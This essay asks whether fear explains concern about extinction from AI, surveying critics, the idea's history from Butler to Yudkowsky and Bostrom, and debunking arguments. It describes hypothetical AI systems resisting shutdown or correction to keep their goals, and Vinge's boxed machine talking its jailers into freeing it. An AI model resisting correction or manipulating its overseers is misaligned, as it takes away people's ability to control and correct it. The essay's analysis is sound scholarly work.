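# Does fear or scarcity thinking explain concern about extinction from AI?

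## What do the critics claim?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many others who study it, think it could one day wipe out humanity. Critics sometimes respond by explaining why people hold this belief. In October 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, published a letter called *The Psychology of AI Doom* in the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. In it, he asks why people who know a good deal about AI warn of scenarios that he considers closer to science fiction than science. Ng mostly points to incentives. He argues that a company can frighten lawmakers into burdening its competitors, and that a founder can impress investors, since a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also attract attention and let the people who give them present themselves as saviours. Ng also describes a psychological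 process in which a person makes a mild remark about danger, gets praise for it, makes a stronger one, and eventually feels bound to stay consistent with the earlier statements.

The quarrel grew much louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television, as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The replies came quickly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and that people who say otherwise "must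 be doing it for ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, collected these remarks and added the obvious rejoinder, which is that fast AI development sells Nvidia's chips. (Hong also noted that guarding against rogue AI would sell chips too.)

### The terms and the basic case

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the AI debate switched between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they meant different things. They proposed keeping "existential" mainly for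 extinction, because most of the argument over AI is about extinction.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Critics often aim their psychological explanations at two overlapping groups, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community grew up around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. It aims to improve reasoning, and has discussed AI risk from early on. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members count reducing AI risk among them. People who think advanced AI poses a serious existential risk are a wider set than either group, and opponents tend to call them all "doomers", though "the concerned" is a plainer name.

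The basic case for concern starts with the possibility that companies will build AI systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. This could happen fast if such systems help design their successors. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what goals such a system should have, so its goals may differ from ours. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. If people noticed that a system had the wrong goals, they would want to switch it off or change them. But a system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running and keeps that goal (an idea called instrumental convergence), so it would have a reason to resist. If it were far more capable than the people trying to correct it, it might succeed.

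AI could also lead to disaster through misuse, for example by helping a small group of people make a new pathogen. The psychological critique mostly concerns machines with aims of their own, but this kind of disaster requires neither such a machine nor superintelligence.

### The causal, truth and practical claims

The objection "They're just afraid" usually combines three claims, and a critic who has argued for one can easily feel that the other two are settled as well.

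The first claim is that fear, or a habit of expecting scarcity, causes people to believe that AI could lead to human extinction. On this view, people who expect AI to kill everyone were anxious long before they had heard of AI, and it has simply given them something new to be anxious about. Testing this would require checking whether they are more anxious, or more inclined to expect shortage, than people who know just as much about AI and aren't worried. Finding fear among the concerned would show very little unless the fear came before the belief, since anyone who became convinced of such a danger would be frightened. It would also help to know what makes people change their minds. If their estimates of the risk change with news about AI systems but not with their mood, that would be evidence against the causal claim.

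A critic's impression of people who worry about extinction from AI is weak evidence on any of these points. Ng conceded this in the 2024 letter, writing that the motives behind any specific person's actions are hard to guess and that arguments about substance ultimately matter most.

The truth claim says that the belief is false, or at least that nothing good supports it. An invented example is "AI is not going to wipe us out. That's a ghost story." Judging this claim takes evidence about AI and the world it would act in, such as whether systems keep getting more capable, whether they pursue goals nobody gave them or resist correction in tests, and whether there is a believable way for a hostile system to kill every human being. The anxieties of the people asking are not part of that evidence. A critic who calls the belief false needs evidence that AI won't cause extinction, while a critic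 who calls it unsupported only has to rebut the reasons given for it. A psychological explanation can help only with the second task, if at all, and how much it can help depends on how far a belief can be judged by its origin.

Critics also claim that fear makes people respond badly. One version is that talk of doom will lead frightened people to make many bad laws. Testing the claim means comparing what frightened people go on to do with what calmer people do when they think the risk is just as large. Critics have predicted different harms. Ng wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023) that worry about extinction was scaring young people away from the field. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that pessimists get depressed and give up, as The Decoder reported. Huang thinks the United States could hurt itself by becoming too fearful of AI.

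The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims almost the opposite of Huang. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that each new warning has led investors to put billions more into the leading AI companies, so that the people most afraid of those companies have made them richer and stronger. Fear could slow AI in one place and speed it up in another, but the two predictions conflict enough that they need to be tested against data. Swoboda and colleagues found that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, which fits Marcus's argument, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry.

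Any of the three claims can hold while the others fail. A man who assumes every noise at night is a burglar will be right on the night a burglar comes, but he may still respond badly. Someone else may reason calmly from bad premises that AI will kill everyone, and respond by writing a sensible letter to a legislator. Critics often fail to separate the claims. Ng's letter includes all three within a page, and Ng assumes the truth claim from the start by setting out to explain why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers".

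In April 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis predicted a pandemic of fear about jobs and AI, caused partly by *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror*. He wondered why anyone who could picture only that future would want to live in it. Altucher reports the conversation in *The Next Big Pandemic*. Diamandis makes both a causal claim and a practical one, but about fear of AI in general, of which fear of extinction is only a part. He leaves open whether some of the fear might be correct.

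### The main versions of the critique

The causal claim needs a cause, and critics have proposed several:

- Science fiction: films and novels about rebellious machines supplied the picture, and people now mistake it for a forecast.
- Projected human drives: people credit machines with their own wish to dominate and survive.
- Scarcity thinking: people who expect shortage and rivalry assume that a more capable being must take what they have.
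- Displaced personal fear: dread of one's own death, or an old trauma, has attached itself to a larger object.
- Apocalyptic habit: people have always expected the end of the world, and AI is the latest thing to hang it on.

Critics were already making these claims by 2021, when *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, included a long list of names that sceptics had given the concern, among them "technopanic", "AI anxiety", "crypto-religious" and "Frankenstein complex". Several of these names are short forms of one of the five explanations.

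The explanation by incentives, which takes up most of Ng's letter and is all that Huang's "ulterior reasons" refers to, is hard to combine with these five. An executive who invents a danger to sell a product is not afraid of it. A critic can therefore say that the concerned are frightened or that they are pretending, but will have trouble saying both about the same person at the same time. Ng avoids this problem by suggesting that people gradually talk themselves into believing in the danger. Ball similarly suggests that the technology companies as a whole cultivated a myth of their own genius and now seem to believe it.

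The evidence is against the claim that concern about extinction is generally a pretence. Marcus dismisses the extinction scenario, but he rejected the attacks on Coxon's character that September and thought there was good reason to believe that at least some of the companies really hold the views Coxon described. Swoboda and colleagues note that technology executives signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists, many of whom had no AI product to sell. That doesn't rule out other motives.

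People concerned about extinction from AI also explain their critics' views psychologically. Yampolskiy attributes scepticism to optimism bias, salaries that depend on unrestricted AI development, and the threat a superior machine would pose to human self-worth. A later survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts objections to AI risk "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". It describes a kind of scarcity thinking among critics, some of whom assume that any attention to AI safety must take attention away from more urgent problems. These psychological explanations, whichever side offers them, don't by themselves show who is right.

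### Critics who argue on substance

Many people who reject the extinction scenario do so without relying on any of these explanations. In 2021, Yampolskiy sorted 35 objections to AI risk into categories. The largest category, with 13 objections, was technical, and included the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that people could always turn the machine off. The strength of such objections doesn't depend on whether the people who worry about extinction are afraid.

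Marcus's main argument in September 2026 was that even if a machine is superintelligent, wants to take over, and nobody manages to unplug it, someone still has to explain how this leads to the death of every human. He said he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. The essay's subtitle calls the scenario an absurd fantasy, which is the language of the psychological critique, but the argument doesn't depend on that phrase.

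Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says that every forecast of extinction from AI rests on untestable assumptions about how events would lead there, which makes the forecasts closer to prophecy than to quantitative prediction. Vermeer and colleagues examined three possible routes (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate) and concluded that anyone trying to cause extinction would have to overcome serious constraints, though they granted that extinction "cannot be ruled out". The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports both the remark and the finding. If the assumptions are untestable, that also counts against Huang's estimate of 0%.

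The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar complaint in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), and suggests that emotional intelligence and appetite for risk help to explain who takes the danger seriously. The stronger point is that forecasts differ widely. One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while the estimate in a study of 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts was a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different periods and different disasters, but most of it is probably disagreement.

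Other critics deny that superintelligent AI will arrive. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create it. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI might arrive, but doubts that it would fail to care about human values.

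That September, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a leading writer of the rationalist community, argued over the difference between attacking an argument and explaining the person who makes it. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or passing on from others, that people worried about extinction are afraid only because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denied ever having called Alexander paranoid. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios and added that attacking an idea is not attacking the person who holds it.

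Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, first addresses what Alexander calls the "meaty arguments", such as Pinker's view that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit. Alexander answers that each generation of AI models has plainly been more intelligent than the last. Alexander adds that critics who pointed to simple sums the early models got wrong have since watched an OpenAI model solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The reply then addresses the complaint about personal attacks separately, as a matter of honour.

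## Where did the concern about extinction from AI begin?

Pinker and Alexander joined a dispute that is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines*, which applied the theory of evolution to steam engines and watches. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals, that people were doing the breeding for them, and that they would one day be the superior race. He thought machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would probably treat them well, so he didn't predict extinction. He still ended by urging readers, not altogether seriously, to destroy every machine. Butler later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited in a 1951 lecture when he said that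 we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

### From Wiener to Vinge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the warning more precise. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener reasoned that a machine can act faster than its operators can follow, so they may be too late to stop it. They therefore have to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that plans wars and measures victory in points. It might choose a plan that wins on points but destroys the nation.

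Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will. But Wiener's argument didn't depend on machines having a will, because the machine in his example does exactly what its makers told it to do.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway progress. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could probably match a human baby, and with slightly more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, science would develop explosively.

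The version that people quote came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

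That condition about docility is the only sign of alarm in the passage. The paper's first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and most of what follows is about theories of the brain, meaning and information retrieval. Good changed his mind much later. In an autobiographical note from 1998, which the documentary maker James Barrat later published, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

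Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction novels, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that the machine Good described would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, mainly because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working.

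Vinge then considered the obvious precautions. One was to lock the machine up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, they could easily come up with "helpful advice" that happened to unlock the door. Another precaution was to build in strict rules of conduct, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour its unrestricted rivals. He thought competition would also defeat a ban, because whoever broke it would gain too much. If these precautions failed, the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and not necessarily the worst.

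Some of this comes from fiction. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt the effect first, because they could no longer write believable stories about the far future. He cited a novel by Greg Bear on how fast the change might be. He based his predicted date on hardware trends and on the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power.

### The extropians and the Singularity Institute

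Some of Vinge's keenest readers were extropians, who hoped that technology would bring superhuman minds and an end to ageing. They were a branch of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to go beyond human limits. For two weeks in September, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued on the extropians' email list about what the Singularity was and how fast it would come, and Vinge answered some of their questions.

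The sharpest exchange was over Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that computing power would go to infinity within four years once computers as capable as people worked on improving computers. Yudkowsky, then 19, had written that computers double in speed every two years because people work on them. When the computers take over that work, the first doubling takes two years, but the next takes only one because the computers are twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to forecast. He also said that with the resources of a Manhattan Project he could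 probably build a superhuman intelligence within five years.

Extinction hardly came up in the posts that Hanson later selected from the debate, but one of the psychological explanations did. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in biblical style in which the Singularity appears to various experts, each of whom sees only their own speciality in it. The "watchers of memes" decide that "it seemeth but another apocalypse meme". The complaint that the Singularity is just the old story of the end of the world was already familiar enough to make fun of in 1998.

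Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the start of SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list on superintelligence and existential risk, to February 2000, and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to July of that year. Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute's own history, the founders' original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that extinction is the default outcome and calls for a complete stop to AI development.

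### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described the reversal in a series of essays in 2008. In one of them, *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls reading *A Step Farther Out*, by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, when he was nine. In this non-fiction book, Pournelle replied to people who had warned in the 1960s and 1970s that the Earth was running out of resources and that massive famines were only years away. Yudkowsky took its main lesson to be hope. Scientists and engineers had made life better, and people who feared what they didn't understand had stood in the way of everything from smallpox vaccination to steam engines. He became "allergized" to anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits.

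In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the extropians that he had borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. When he read a sentence on page 47 about human history reaching "a kind of singularity", he said, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. The book is a collection of stories, and the sentence comes from Vinge's commentary on them.

Yudkowsky doesn't sound frightened in the rest of the post. He had come to think that a superintelligence might take everyone apart for spare atoms because that was efficient. He accepted this, writing that every earlier generation had died too and that perhaps it would not be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He added that his dedication to the Singularity stayed about the same whether he put the chances of such outcomes at 0% or 90%, which let him weigh the arguments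 "calmly and without worry".

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs his earlier argument for going ahead with superintelligence. The argument starts from the premise that there is some chance life has a meaning and some chance it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot favour one action over another, and people may as well act as if life has a meaning. They have failed to work out what it is, so they need a superintelligence to find out. If someone objected that the machine might kill everyone, Yudkowsky could reply that either killing everyone would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

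By 2008 he could hardly bear to write this argument down. The cancelling step works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it proves nothing specific to a meaningless life. Worse, he had assumed without noticing that whatever reasoning moves an arbitrary mind to act must be what people mean by "right".

His first doubts were about molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts say that it would be easy to defend against, for example with walls made of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. During that argument he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk, and concluded that he had missed this because he was too attached to the benefits. He still kept his plan, but now because he thought AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did.

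In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky raised the question of whether an AI mind would help people or harm them, and proposed a design for a benevolent one. At that stage he still thought one should use such a design just as a precaution.

Yudkowsky dates the break to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traces it to a science fiction story he was trying to write, which he calls "an embarrassing confession". The story had a device that forced a particular outcome, and therefore whatever had to come before it. The device didn't think or evolve. Until then, Yudkowsky had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. Comparing them with the device, he saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called this an optimization process. An AI could do the same with a model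 linking actions to outcomes and a rule for scoring the outcomes, and the rule would not have to favour people. Looking again at his 1997 design, he saw that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was later the institute's head of research, remembers the order of events differently. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he writes that Yudkowsky visited his company in New York in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's), or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which he was developing to create AGI. Goertzel sees a contradiction between the two that has lasted for decades.

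This doesn't fit well with the institute's account of its own founding that year, but both may be roughly right. Somebody who wants to be first and considers his rivals careless has reason to do both things. Goertzel was writing 25 years after the visit, and Yudkowsky warns that people who were there have corrected his memory and that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. Yudkowsky's 1998 post is better evidence than either man's recollections because he wrote it at the time. He already thought then that AI might kill everyone, and he wanted to build it anyway. If fear had produced the belief, we would expect the fear to come first. One man's history can't establish why thousands of others came to agree with him, but he is the person most often accused of starting the concern.

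### Philosophers, LessWrong and effective altruists

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose views also came up in the 1998 debate, brought the subject into academia. His background, according to Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, is in physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave that term roughly its present meaning and listed ways humanity might end, including a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom also warned that fiction distorts our sense of which futures are realistic, because heroes fighting off robot warriors make a better film than everyone suddenly dying, even if the second is much more likely.

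Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a large readership in 2014. It includes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that Bostrom drew largely on ideas from members of Yudkowsky's institute and of his own Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, after more than a decade of conversation on mailing lists. Goertzel says that Yudkowsky had aired every idea in the book earlier and more thoroughly. Campos runs an AI safety organisation, so his and Schiff's account is partly an insider's history, but they share outsiders' criticism that only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a technical background in AI.

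Yudkowsky, meanwhile, had begun studying the psychology of judgement, particularly Daniel Kahneman's work on errors in reasoning. It helped him describe how his own thinking had gone wrong in 1997, when he had asked "Am I allowed to believe?" of ideas he liked and "Am I forced to believe?" of ideas he disliked. He wrote hundreds of essays on such mistakes for Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong, and these became the core reading of the rationalist community. He brought the study of bias into the argument about AI to explain his own optimism. Around the same time, the Singularity Institute was telling readers that a "robot rebellion" was science fiction and that the more plausible danger was an indifferent machine using resources people need to live.

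Some readers of these essays went on to build AI. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that rivals who wanted to win the prize were ignoring basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers". He later introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, who became DeepMind's first investor.

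Effective altruism took its name in 2011, and its members reached AI by way of a general method for comparing causes. They multiply three quantities:

- Scale: how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem.
- Tractability: how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglect: how large a percentage increase an extra dollar buys.

Together these give the good done per extra dollar. Another $1 million doubles the resources of a field with $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field with $1 billion. AI safety was a tiny field for years, so it scored very well on neglect.

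The scale of extinction as a problem depends on how one counts future generations. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compared the loss from delaying technology with the loss from extinction. A civilisation that spread into space could last for more than a billion years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The young Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite lesson, that delay should be avoided. Bostrom's calculation assumes that it is a loss if future people never exist, which many philosophers reject. But the scale is large even if only people now alive count, since a 1% chance that they will all die is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths.

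Critics noticed early that huge stakes can make any small probability look urgent. Phil Goetz, a commenter on the same 2008 essay, compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that there are better-understood extinction risks, such as asteroids, where spending clearly reduces the danger. He wrote that if the chance of disaster from AI were low enough, one could neglect it and spend the money on those risks instead. By that reasoning, the case for concern about AI depends on whether anyone can estimate the probability of disaster.

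Holden Karnofsky, who would become the field's most important funder, began as a critic. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) concluded that the institute had no well-argued case that its work was beneficial and important. From 2016 he built up a programme on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Campos and Schiff report that the programme had made $330 million in grants by 2023. Elon Musk had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. These sums made an enormous difference to a small field, but they were far less than the billions that investors were putting into generative AI.

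Karnofsky's change of mind is some evidence that the arguments persuaded people who didn't want to believe them, though the circle was small and friendship can also persuade people. Not all the new money went to pessimists. Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected AI to improve gradually and thought that making it safe was hard but manageable. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and people in the field still argue about whether the grant helped speed up the AI development they feared. Its defenders say that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant gave the foundation some say in the company's approach to safety.

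### From a niche to the newspapers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the discussion had spread beyond these circles. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed it, and so did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

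Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so company heads and professors who disagreed about all three could easily sign it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning almost word for word to the European Parliament.

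Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made a much stronger claim in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Goertzel thought they had slid from "we can't rule it out" to near-certainty, as MIRI had been doing for 15 or 20 years.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter proposing to slow their own industry's progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. This is much less than the halt MIRI wants, and signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to a view about extinction.

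### The critical historians

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to the movement, treat this history as that of an ideology. They group transhumanism, extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and three related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace this group to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". They argue that the people racing to build superintelligence and the people warning against it share a utopian belief in a nearly all-powerful machine, and that both distract from the harm AI companies do now.

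The lineage Gebru and Torres describe is real. Campos and Schiff, who are more sympathetic, describe much the same one, and Yudkowsky has never hidden his connection to it. The link to eugenics is weaker but has some published support. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, meaning more intelligent people having fewer children, in his list of risks, though he judged them too slow to matter. But if Gebru and Torres are right about the motive, it was hope, so their history is hard to reconcile with the claim that the concern began in fear.

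Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the literature rather than the movement. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, frequent descriptions of AI in human terms, and little attention to the power of the technology companies. Those are serious complaints about the academic work, but the researchers searched only two databases of journal articles, so they left out most of the essays and books in which the movement's founders made their case.

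Any history centred on the extropians will also leave out people who became concerned in other ways. Wiener died in 1964, decades before the extropian mailing list existed, and Hinton and Bengio came to the concern after careers spent building neural networks.

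## Does the origin of a belief count against it?

Some of the ideas behind the concern about AI came to people in odd ways. Yudkowsky was struggling with a science fiction story when he saw why his own AI design would have wiped out humanity. But judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from is a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A machine that ranks outcomes by a rule will favour people only if the rule does, whether Yudkowsky realised this while writing fiction or read it in an engineering textbook.

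### Lewis and Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books and a defender of Christianity, thought that one form of this mistake was common enough to need a name. Lewis (1941), in *Bulverism*, imagined its inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he need never refute anyone. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the error. (The father was right, as anyone with a ruler can check.)

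To show what was wrong with this, Lewis supposed that he had done his accounts and concluded that he had a large bank balance. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't find out whether the conclusion is right by examining Lewis's state of mind. The friend has to check the sum. Lewis's wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

Lewis was complaining about followers of Freud and Marx, who put their opponents' beliefs down to hidden complexes or class interest. In the fuller text, in the collection *God in the Dock*, he asked whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some. If they taint all thoughts, they taint Freudian and Marxist theory too, and if they taint only some, we need a way to tell which. Lewis thought the only way was to check the reasoning. He also noticed that people on any side can explain away their opponents' beliefs like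 this. An atheist can say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven, and a Christian can answer that modern people have every reason to hope nobody will judge them, but neither remark helps to decide whether Christianity is true.

Lewis's bank balance example suits his case because the friend can see the accounts. If a stranger asked the friend for a loan and promised that he had plenty in the bank, the friend would have only his word. That word would be weaker evidence if the stranger always believed he was rich, although he might still have the money. Lewis accepted something close to this later in the essay, when he wrote that a belief is worthless if we can account for it entirely by causes, with no reasons among them. So a critic can use the origin of a belief against it, but has to show that good reasons played no real part.

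### What a debunking argument needs

Philosophers call this kind of criticism a debunking argument. In the case of AI, a critic would argue that fear, an old trauma or a taste for science fiction would have produced the concern whether or not AI was dangerous, and that the people concerned have no better grounds for it. If both claims are true, their belief is unsupported, but AI may still be dangerous, just as a horse may win even if someone bet on it only because they liked its name.

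Everyone's beliefs owe something to upbringing, friends and luck, so these influences can't all discredit a belief. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks which ones should worry us. One of her examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

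Vavova also imagines an experiment in which a volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of ill elderly people, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then write to tell her that they hid cues in the video for half the volunteers, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell her which half she was in. She can't reasonably argue that her conclusion about pets is correct and that she therefore didn't see the cues. There is a 50% chance that the cues distorted her judgement, so she should become less confident. The experimenters might in principle have been influenced by hidden cues too, but they have no particular reason to think so and don't need to become less confident.

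Vavova concludes from such cases that you should lower your confidence to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken. That reason has to be independent of the belief and of the arguments that led you to it. The mere possibility of error doesn't count as a good reason.

Fear is only a possible explanation for someone's concern about extinction until somebody compares anxious people with equally well-informed calm ones. Cohen's story suggests another test. Suppose that equally able young researchers tend to fear extinction if their first job was at one AI company and to dismiss the idea if it was at another, and that chance decided who went where. Then both the worried and the dismissive would have reason to be less sure of their views. The same pattern would not give them that reason if they had picked their employers because of what they already believed.

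Philosophers disagree about how much it matters to discover where a belief came from. Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could regard the upbringing that led them to it as good luck. Vavova objects that, by that reasoning, a person could dismiss the news that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational view, which removes some of the worry. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues nearly the opposite, that learning where a belief came from can by itself weaken a person's justification for it.

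In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi suggests that a suspicious origin doesn't justify giving up a belief in what the paper calls "gray cases", but does give the believer a reason to re-examine it. This may be the most useful suggestion for the AI debate.

### How much is an alarm worth?

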